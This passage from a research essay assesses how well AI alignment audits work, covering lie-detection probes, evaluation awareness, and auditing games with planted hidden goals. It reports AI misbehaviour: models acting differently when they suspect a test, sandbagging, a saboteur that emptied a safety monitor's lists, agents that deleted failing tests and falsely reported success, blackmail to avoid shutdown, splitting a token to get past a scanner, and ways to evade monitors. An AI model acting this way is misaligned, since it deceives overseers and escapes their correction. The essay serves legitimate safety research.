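The test would also need harmless cases that share features a probe might detect instead of deception: honest mistakes, fiction about liars, and truthful reports from agents under the same pressure. If the probe detected both false claims and concealment without flagging these cases, the best explanation would be that it had found a common feature of deception. If only probes made for each kind of deception succeeded, an overseer would need a separate probe for every kind she could think of and would have little protection against the kinds she hadn't.

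Even if a probe could detect misleading reports, that would not show whether the agent was being strategic. A counterfactual test could help. If an agent stops making a false claim when it learns that the user can read the log, then, like the poker player, it is probably responding to what the user would believe.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they help auditors as one tool among several, which a probe can do even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. The strong hope is that they support claims such as "with at least 95% probability, this model does not believe it has that goal". Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. To test whether a detector can support such claims, researchers must first show that a model believes something it denies,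 which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore only build test cases from lies that some existing method can already expose, so the tests leave out the models that worry overseers most, whose lies no method can expose.

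## Whether good behaviour counts when a model suspects a test

An overseer can usually judge what a model does without knowing what it believes, but this is harder when the model believes it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, it may not behave as well in real use, where it has less reason to suspect one.

Assessors disagree about how much weight to give good behaviour when a model suspects a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. OpenAI keeps using its tests and tries to measure how far the results differ from the model's behaviour in real use.

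Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness". This awareness does no harm if the model would have acted the same way without it. A driver who knows that her passenger is an examiner may still drive as she does alone. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may recognise a test but should behave as it would outside one.

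Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *t* of test runs and a share *u* of real ones. It misbehaves at a rate *a* when it is suspicious and at a rate *b* when it isn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

test rate − real rate = (*t* − *u*)(*a* − *b*).

For example, a model might suspect a test in 70% of test runs and 10% of real ones, and misbehave 2% of the time when suspicious and 12% otherwise. It would then misbehave in 5% of test runs but 11% of real ones. If suspicion made no difference to how often the model misbehaved, the test would be accurate however often the model recognised it. If suspicion made the model behave worse, the test would overstate how often it misbehaves in real use.

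### Measuring recognition

The easiest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to have a second model read its chain of thought and flag remarks about being tested. This misses any suspicion the first model doesn't write down, and the remarks it does write can be obscure. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice that a model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it.

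Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, who did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents doing tasks. All the models answered "test" too often. But asking the question prompts the model to consider whether there was a test, and a model that answers correctly may not have thought of that while doing the original task.

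Activations can show what the model represented at the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. As with deception probes, the separation could partly reflect differences in format or topic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, and ran the model on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as aware if a grader found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

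By this measure, recognition exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. It mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The 5% threshold is close to the rate at which the same procedure flagged ordinary coding sessions, which was 2 of 50. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score just above 5% on a single evaluation means little. Individual descriptions are also unreliable. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, their claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, and their specific quotes or numbers 24% of the time.

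Better support comes from experiments in which the team made the tests more or less recognisable. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the laboratory. Measured recognition fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be noise. On six evaluations, steering the model towards "this is a test" raised measured recognition, and steering it away lowered it.

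So the method probably detects recognition, but its percentages don't measure how strongly, or even how often, the model suspected a test. If signs of suspicion appear at 2% of a response's tokens, a sample of 50 tokens has a 64% chance of including one. If they appear at 0.2%, the chance is under 10%. In the blackmail scenario, the autoencoder detected less recognition than the model had stated in writing, apparently because the statement took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long.

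Anthropic has since scored whole audit transcripts. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each one, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test awareness are connected to something the model chose to do. According to cheema, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. He fairly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model thinks of a test and then declines to lie, a judge reading the transcript can't tell whether it would have lied had it not thought of the test.

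### Editing the suspicion out of the reasoning

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how a model's reasoning about being in a test affects its covert actions, in which it deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Covert actions increased when they removed this reasoning from the chain of thought and decreased when they inserted it, according to OpenAI's summary of the work.

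This casts some doubt on the fall in o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% after anti-scheming training, because the same training made the model more aware of tests. But awareness probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Even if suspicion always prevented covert action, the model would have to suspect a test in about 97% of the runs where it would otherwise have acted covertly. On a separate set of conversations that resembled real use, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. Awareness may be one reason this improvement was smaller, but OpenAI doesn't fully understand the difference and warns that the two results come from different methods.

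The effect of such edits also varies between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models (whose weights anyone can download). As with other failed interventions, this doesn't show that suspicion is irrelevant, because the model's activations may still represent it.

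Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for the origin of this awareness in an experimental training run from o3's development, which rewarded capability and came before any safety training. The run contained no alignment tasks, but during it the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming, their broader term for reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task's scenario, rose on both kinds of test.

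The model did not always behave better when it reasoned more about oversight. In one scenario, it fills in a private survey and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The model reasoned about oversight more and more during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

A fall in stated awareness is just as hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between a late stage of the experimental run and o3's release. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

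### Steering against recognition

Steering can in principle suppress a model's suspicion even when the model never writes it down. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment from Claude Sonnet 4.5's documentation. Anthropic's researchers steered the model against some of the features that had become more prominent during alignment training. When they suppressed the features for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

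Hobbhahn says this is what one would expect if the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. But the model probably uses a feature for suspicious content for more than recognising tests. It needs suspicion to notice a forged invoice or a stranger posing as its administrator, and without it the model might comply with a harmful request because it had become gullible. Other features on the list, such as those for fictional content and machine-written text, also cover more than tests.

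Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the same steering to real tasks on which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If misbehaviour rose there too, the steering would be changing something besides the model's recognition of tests. Steering in random directions at the same strength would show how much misbehaviour comes from disturbing the model at all.

Researchers can be more certain when they have planted the test-dependent behaviour themselves. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that steering can work, but researchers cannot check a naturally trained model in the same way, because they do not know in advance how it behaves when it does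 not suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises results from Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but that the size and direction of the change varied between models.

*Interpretability*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists detecting and preventing evaluation awareness as an open problem and says that no such intervention has yet proved to be a reliable, central technique. It proposes searching for prompt wordings that keep the model's internal signs of awareness low, instead of altering its activations. This avoids pushing the model into an unnatural state, but the search would favour any wording that lowers the measured signs, even if the model still suspects a test.

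### When a test makes a model look worse

Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, although most discussion of evaluation awareness assumes that they behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared results from a test at OpenAI of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae reports. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

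The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent). An agent that finds "do not change this folder" in a file might mistake the warning for a planted instruction and ignore it because it thinks that is how to pass the test.

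These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the result, since some scenarios may be both harder and more misleading about the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen therefore told the models what the test was for. Naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but most of them had already worked that out, so this doesn't show that recognising a test has no effect. The overall success rate was 46.1%. It would have been about 15 points higher if all runs had succeeded at the same rate as those with the right guess, which is less than half of the largest gap.

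The comparison matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to establish a general pattern. OpenAI nevertheless concluded in its December post on measuring alignment that test scores helped to rank the models, even though models that reason a lot about how they will be judged respected warnings more often in production than in the test. That is believable when the scores are far apart, but when they are close, unequal gaps between test and production can reverse the order. For example, a model that scored 50% in the test and 37 points higher in production would do better in real use (87%) than one that scored 60% in the test and 10 points higher in production (70%).

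Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme example. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", on the worst environments they could find, including broken tasks that rewarded cheating. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, just as the ordinary model did. But Anthropic could get it to help with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. Anyone who gave this model an obvious test would overestimate how often it misbehaves with ordinary users.

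Other models behave better when told they are being tested, which is the pattern people usually fear. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked by giving the model an objective.

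All these results make sense if models try to do what they think the test rewards. A model that expects credit for caution will look safer than it is, while one that expects credit for finishing the task, or for ignoring suspicious text, can look more dangerous than it is. So *a* − *b* in the formula above can be negative for one test and positive for another, even with the same model.

Capability tests have a similar problem, because a model may underperform on purpose, and an overseer who trusted its score would underestimate what it can do. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased in this scenario during the experimental run, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment. Between that run and release, o3's rate of misaligned actions in the high-score version rose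 from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### Getting closer to real use

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic computer systems. The company says its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, so it intends to keep other arguments for safety alongside realistic tests.

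Reducing suspicion helps even if some remains, because the informative runs are those in which the model suspects nothing. Suppose a developer sees no failures in 1,000 trials, but the model suspected a test in 800 of them. By the rule of three, the remaining 200 support an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate when the model is unsuspecting, whereas 1,000 such runs would have supported 0.3%. If better scenarios cut the suspicious runs to 200, the bound falls to about 0.4%. These bounds depend on the developer correctly identifying runs in which the model suspected a test without saying so. The runs without suspicion may also be the ones with milder temptations, since a dramatic temptation is itself a sign of a test.

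OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in replays of real conversations as in production, and much more often in traditional evaluations. Of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the replay gave a better estimate than the previous model's production rate for 8. That is promising, but if the two methods were equally good, the replay would still do at least this well about 11% of the time.

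A replay can only contain situations that have already occurred. If no user has ever given a model control of a company's payments, old conversations can't show how it would handle those payments. Long agent tasks are also harder to replay than chats, because the new model may take an action whose result nobody recorded, so the simulation has to generate that result.

Outside assessors usually have no access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine whether public chats could be used instead. Public data would let outsiders run more natural tests, but the people who share their chats may use models differently from those who don't.

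Overseers can also observe real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Selena Zhang of the research organisation Transluce analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. She found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and of misrepresenting success in about another 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests had been converted. Others falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

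But a model can be suspicious in real use too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that good behaviour might depend on whether the model believes it is being monitored, rather than whether it believes it is being tested. A model working with sensitive data could conclude that its actions are less likely to be logged, and therefore behave worse. If it is right, the sessions in which it misbehaves are also less likely to appear in the overseer's records.

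## How often the methods find what was planted

Nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden goals, so researchers estimate detection rates on models with planted flaws. In an auditing game, they give such a model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the investigators find it.

### Games with human investigators

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

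The planted objective was to do whatever a reward model, a program that grades answers during training, would score highly. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, its training text included invented documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigator could easily notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but finding out why the model had put it there was much harder.

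Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes with this model relied crucially on access to the training data, presumably because people could search it and find the Oxford documents. An outside assessor may not have that access, and if a goal arose by accident, the data may contain no such documents.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), and its investigators lost. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to seem less capable. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a secret password. It also trained odd but harmless habits into some of the models to confuse the investigators, who had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to put both sandbaggers at 90% or more and the other three at 50%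 or less, with clear evidence for each accusation.

| Model | What the first team had done | Investigators' estimate without training access | Estimate with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
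| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

At first the investigators had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes, but they couldn't train the models. They judged only Oak correctly, and they recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Their correct judgment of Oak was partly luck, because they were more confident that it sandbagged on a set of reasoning questions, where it didn't, than on the hacking challenges, where it did.

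They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, which exposed it. They cleared Maple but lost confidence about Oak, and in the end were right about two of the five models. Calling all five harmless would have been right for three.

The investigators ran out of time before trying this training on the hacking challenges, where it would have exposed Oak. Still, the training works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. One correct example restored both sandbaggers to full performance, but some harmless models also improved, so a rise in scores doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

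The deception probes did better than the investigators realised, correctly indicating deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tasks. But they also responded to double negatives, and the first team had planted a habit of using these because it had seen probes respond to them before. The investigators found the probe results hard to trust and gave them little weight.

Anthropic's auditors did much better in January 2026, on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was solved.

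The auditing agent Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions, and Bowman then had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

On its own, the automated audit would have identified only one of the three saboteur models. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, and the summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned it. But the overall report omitted it, and the average scores barely differed between models, because the harmless ones also behaved oddly fairly often. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

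The title describes the saboteurs as overt because they had no training in hiding what they did. Auditors caught all three, but three is a small sample. If the true detection rate were only 37%, they would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

### Automated investigators

People who have played an auditing game know the answer and can't play it again, so researchers have started using AI agents as investigators. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The planted behaviours were also shallow. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, the developers had put them in the models' background instructions instead of training them in. One of the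 three behaviours the agent missed was quietly doing poor research, which an auditor can easily mistake for a lack of ability.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the Haiku model from the 2025 game to agents run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original study. Some of the agents could use the team's natural language autoencoder. Anthropic reports that agents without the training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had the autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even if they had other interpretability tools.

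The autoencoder helped a lot, but the agents still failed more than five-sixths of the time. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read in some descriptions of the activations that this was a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers changed the grading rules so that an agent could win with evidence from the model's internals, because the older rules gave too little credit for it. The change was reasonable, but it favours the tool they were testing. The results also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. Output from one trained on a later layer often referred to particular habits but never to reward models, and an investigator who doesn't know the answer can't tell which layer is right.

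Plain search through the training data could do just as well. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the Oxford documents, often found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder then added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

AuditBench tests investigators on many more flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models.

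An agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools. The scoring is lenient and gives no false-alarm rate, because every model has a flaw and wrong guesses aren't penalized.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
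|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A store of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Any one of three unusual ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it. In user sampling, the model writes what the user would say next, and in text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. All three can draw out information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant, and none requires access to the model's internals.

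### Good tools that don't help an agent

The same three prompting methods did not help when the agent had to operate them itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved this by generating many varied prompts and returning all the answers.

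Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it alone but still not help an agent reach the right conclusion. Some tools hindered the agents. Agents with the Petri transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and many of those questions followed up ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads.

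Agents can also fail to understand the evidence they have. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests. In response, the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never looked for the cheating.

White-box tools did help with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one of these models, which was biased against AI regulation, plain chat found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, and a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14. But prefilling and text completion with a helper model each found it in 15.

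On this benchmark, clever prompting did better than reading activations. That may not hold elsewhere, because the result depends on how the researchers planted the flaws. Text completion succeeded in up to 87% of runs on models trained on documents, and asking such a model to continue a document is especially likely to expose the flaw. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also a fairly small model, and a more capable one might get more out of the same activations.

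### Whether an assessment would catch a coherent hidden goal

Before a release, the overseer needs to know how likely the whole assessment would be to catch a model with a coherent hidden goal that influences most of what the model does. Anthropic gives no figure for this in its report on Mythos Preview, but it describes evidence that an overseer could use to try to estimate one.

That evidence includes the latest of the company's exercises, in which the auditors missed the planted model. The model had learned to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, where it kept notes from one session to the next. An audit made up of separate conversations is unlikely to trigger this behavior.

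Anthropic argues that the miss is less serious than it looks because nobody in the company was using models in a way that would have triggered the behaviour, so a real model with the same flaw would have done no harm through it. This argument is reasonable but limited, since Anthropic considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use, and a new tool could create them at any time. Its better argument is that two other checks caught the model. The monitor that reviews records of models at work detected the bugs, and the tools that screen training data flagged the data that had taught the behaviour.

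Anthropic also thinks that auditors are more likely to catch a coherent goal than a flaw with a narrow trigger, because the goal is active in far more situations. The model would also have to keep the goal secret, and recent Claude models are bad at keeping secrets. When Anthropic gave them a password to keep secret, none could protect it reliably against an investigator agent in long conversations. In another test, Mythos Preview had to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models.

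On this basis, Anthropic is "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview couldn't have concealed a coherent hidden goal from the assessment. The argument has gaps, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. A model with a hidden goal would have a reason to fail tests of secrecy on purpose. A password in the prompt may also be harder to keep secret than a goal learned in training. And training penalises open misbehaviour, so a model that still has a coherent bad goal afterwards is more likely to have learned to be careful.

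The exercises don't give a useful detection rate either. Anthropic's report mentions nine planted models, not counting those whose flaws were only background instructions: the Haiku model, the three saboteurs, the model with the memory file, and four from a study in which misalignment developed during a realistic training process. Auditors caught eight of the nine. If these nine were a random sample of bad models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 52% to almost 100%.

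But these models aren't a random sample. Anthropic describes deliberately making the flaw hard to find in only two of them, the Haiku model and the one with the memory file. Auditors caught one of the two, and with so few cases the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 1% to 99%. So the detection rate for well-hidden goals, which the overseer most wants to know, has barely been measured.

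### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a flaw that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Their agents also knew that there was something to find. A person auditing an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is, and may stop looking after a few hours without finding anything.

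In AuditBench, the success rate depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. For the same 14 behaviours, the average rate was 51.3% with the planting method that made them easiest to find and 22.2% with the one that made them hardest. Given this gap, nobody can confidently predict the rate for a flaw that arose unintentionally.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find, because people have worked to hide them. The team that made Cedar trained it to copy a much weaker model's answers, down to the probability of each word, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The team also trained the sandbagging in directly, so the chain of thought contained no plan for investigators to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch, but might also adapt to the investigators' methods.

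Results from Anthropic's monitor show how much a detection rate depends on who designs the test cases. The version in use when the company published its report caught all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways round the monitoring, which caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. A model that had read about the monitor's weaknesses might hit on that strategy, but one that knew nothing about them probably would not.

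So the direction of the error depends on the kind of natural flaw. A bad habit that a model picks up by accident may be easy to see once it occurs, because nothing has taught the model to hide it. For habits like that, games with well-hidden flaws make the methods look worse than they are. Results from Llama 3.3 70B or Haiku 3.5 are probably too optimistic for a capable model that hides a goal on purpose, since those two models are much less able than it is to work out what an auditor is looking for.

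The four models from the realistic training process come closest to natural cases. An automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models, and a short manual review found deception serious enough to start a major investigation. That is encouraging, but the same review found worrying behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them. In ordinary work, an auditor who finds worrying behaviour in every model still has to decide which ones to stop.

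### Whether different checks miss the same models

As the earlier example of five checks showed, combining methods helps much less if they all miss the same models.

Suppose there are 1,000 models with hidden goals and three checks, each of which misses 40% of them. If the errors are independent, the first check misses 400 models, the second misses 160 of those, and the third misses 64 of the 160, so together they miss 6.4%. If all three miss the same 400 models, the second and third checks add nothing.

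If three checks all missed the same 200 of 1,000 models, and each independently missed a quarter of the other 800, each check alone would miss 40% of the models. All three together would miss about 21%.

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of methods miss different things. Ordinary monitoring caught the model with the memory file after the audit had missed it. In the sandbagging game, the probes picked up deception that the investigators' black-box methods were poor at detecting.

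AuditBench allows a rough estimate of how often agents with different tools miss the same behaviour. Agents with plain chat found one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, and another, agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 17. Agents that also had Petri transcripts found them in 37 and 41 runs, respectively. Averaged over the two behaviours, each kind of agent missed about 40% of the time. If the runs for each behaviour are independent, one run of each kind would both miss about 15% of the time, close to the 16% expected if the errors were independent overall. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two of the 14 behaviours to show that the tools differ, so combining the tools would probably help less across the full set.

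Other results from the benchmark suggest that different methods can miss the same behaviour. Plain chat rarely found the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, and none of the five white-box tools helped, so running all five would have gained an overseer almost nothing over running one. User sampling with a helper model found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the users it invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic. On the models with the hardest combination of training, every tool did about as badly as plain chat or worse.

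The errors of different checks therefore seem to overlap partly. They are probably closer to independent when the checks look at different things, such as an audit before release and a monitor during use, and closer to complete overlap when the tools are similar or the flaws are very well hidden. Researchers could measure the overlap by running the same checks on the same models with planted flaws and counting how many models two checks both miss. With the rates in the example, they would expect about 9 such models out of 56 if the errors were independent and 14 in the mixed case. Chance could easily produce a difference this large, so researchers could barely distinguish the two cases even with a benchmark as large as AuditBench.

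## What developers and regulators claim on this evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, the company named four of these assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

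### Apollo's four claims

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, which here means roughly that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will assess:

- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
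- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Most evidence about incentives is in the training records, not in the finished model. Apollo Research argues that tests of a model's final version are not enough to assess scheming, and that outsiders should also study intermediate versions, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and training results, including the available reasoning and the rewards. The article also reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user.

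If assessors read a random sample of the records and find no rewarded subversion, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate. But an incentive to subvert can exist even if the records contain no such case, if a subversive answer would have scored well had the model tried one. To test this counterfactual, assessors can write a subversive answer, submit it to the grading program and compare its score with an honest answer's. At best, they could conclude from both checks that the rate of rewarded subversion in the records was below some bound, and that the graders they tested did not favour the kinds of subversion they wrote.

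The claim about evaluations and red-teaming concerns adversarial testing. Apollo Research can establish it by running the tests, because it only describes their outcome. Establishing what that outcome implies about untested situations is much harder. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". This finding is comparative, so it could be true even if all the models compared were dangerous. Apollo could make a finding of no evidence more informative by running the same tests on models deliberately trained to be subversive and publishing its detection rate, although that rate might not carry over to subversion that arose without such training.

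Internal use is easier to assess in one respect, because it leaves a finite record and nobody has to extrapolate. The main method is monitoring, which already uses probes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of monitored use.

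Suppose the monitoring catches 60% of attempts at subversion, and its misses are independent. It would miss three out of three attempts 6.4% of the time and four out of four 2.6% of the time, so a record without alarms makes four or more attempts unlikely. If it catches only 10% of attempts, it would miss 28 out of 28 about 5% of the time. If a model has found a trick that the monitoring always misses, the model could have used it any number of times without raising an alarm.

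The answer will also depend on what Apollo counts as an attempt and on which models and months it examines, since OpenAI's agreement limits the assessment to specific models and periods. The company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but its coverage was narrower before the summer. OpenAI's long-running model arguably subverted a safeguard when it split up a login token to get it past a scanner. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and a model can be out of control without hiding anything. But the claim that no OpenAI model has ever attempted subversion in internal use already looks doubtful, so Apollo can probably support only a narrower claim.

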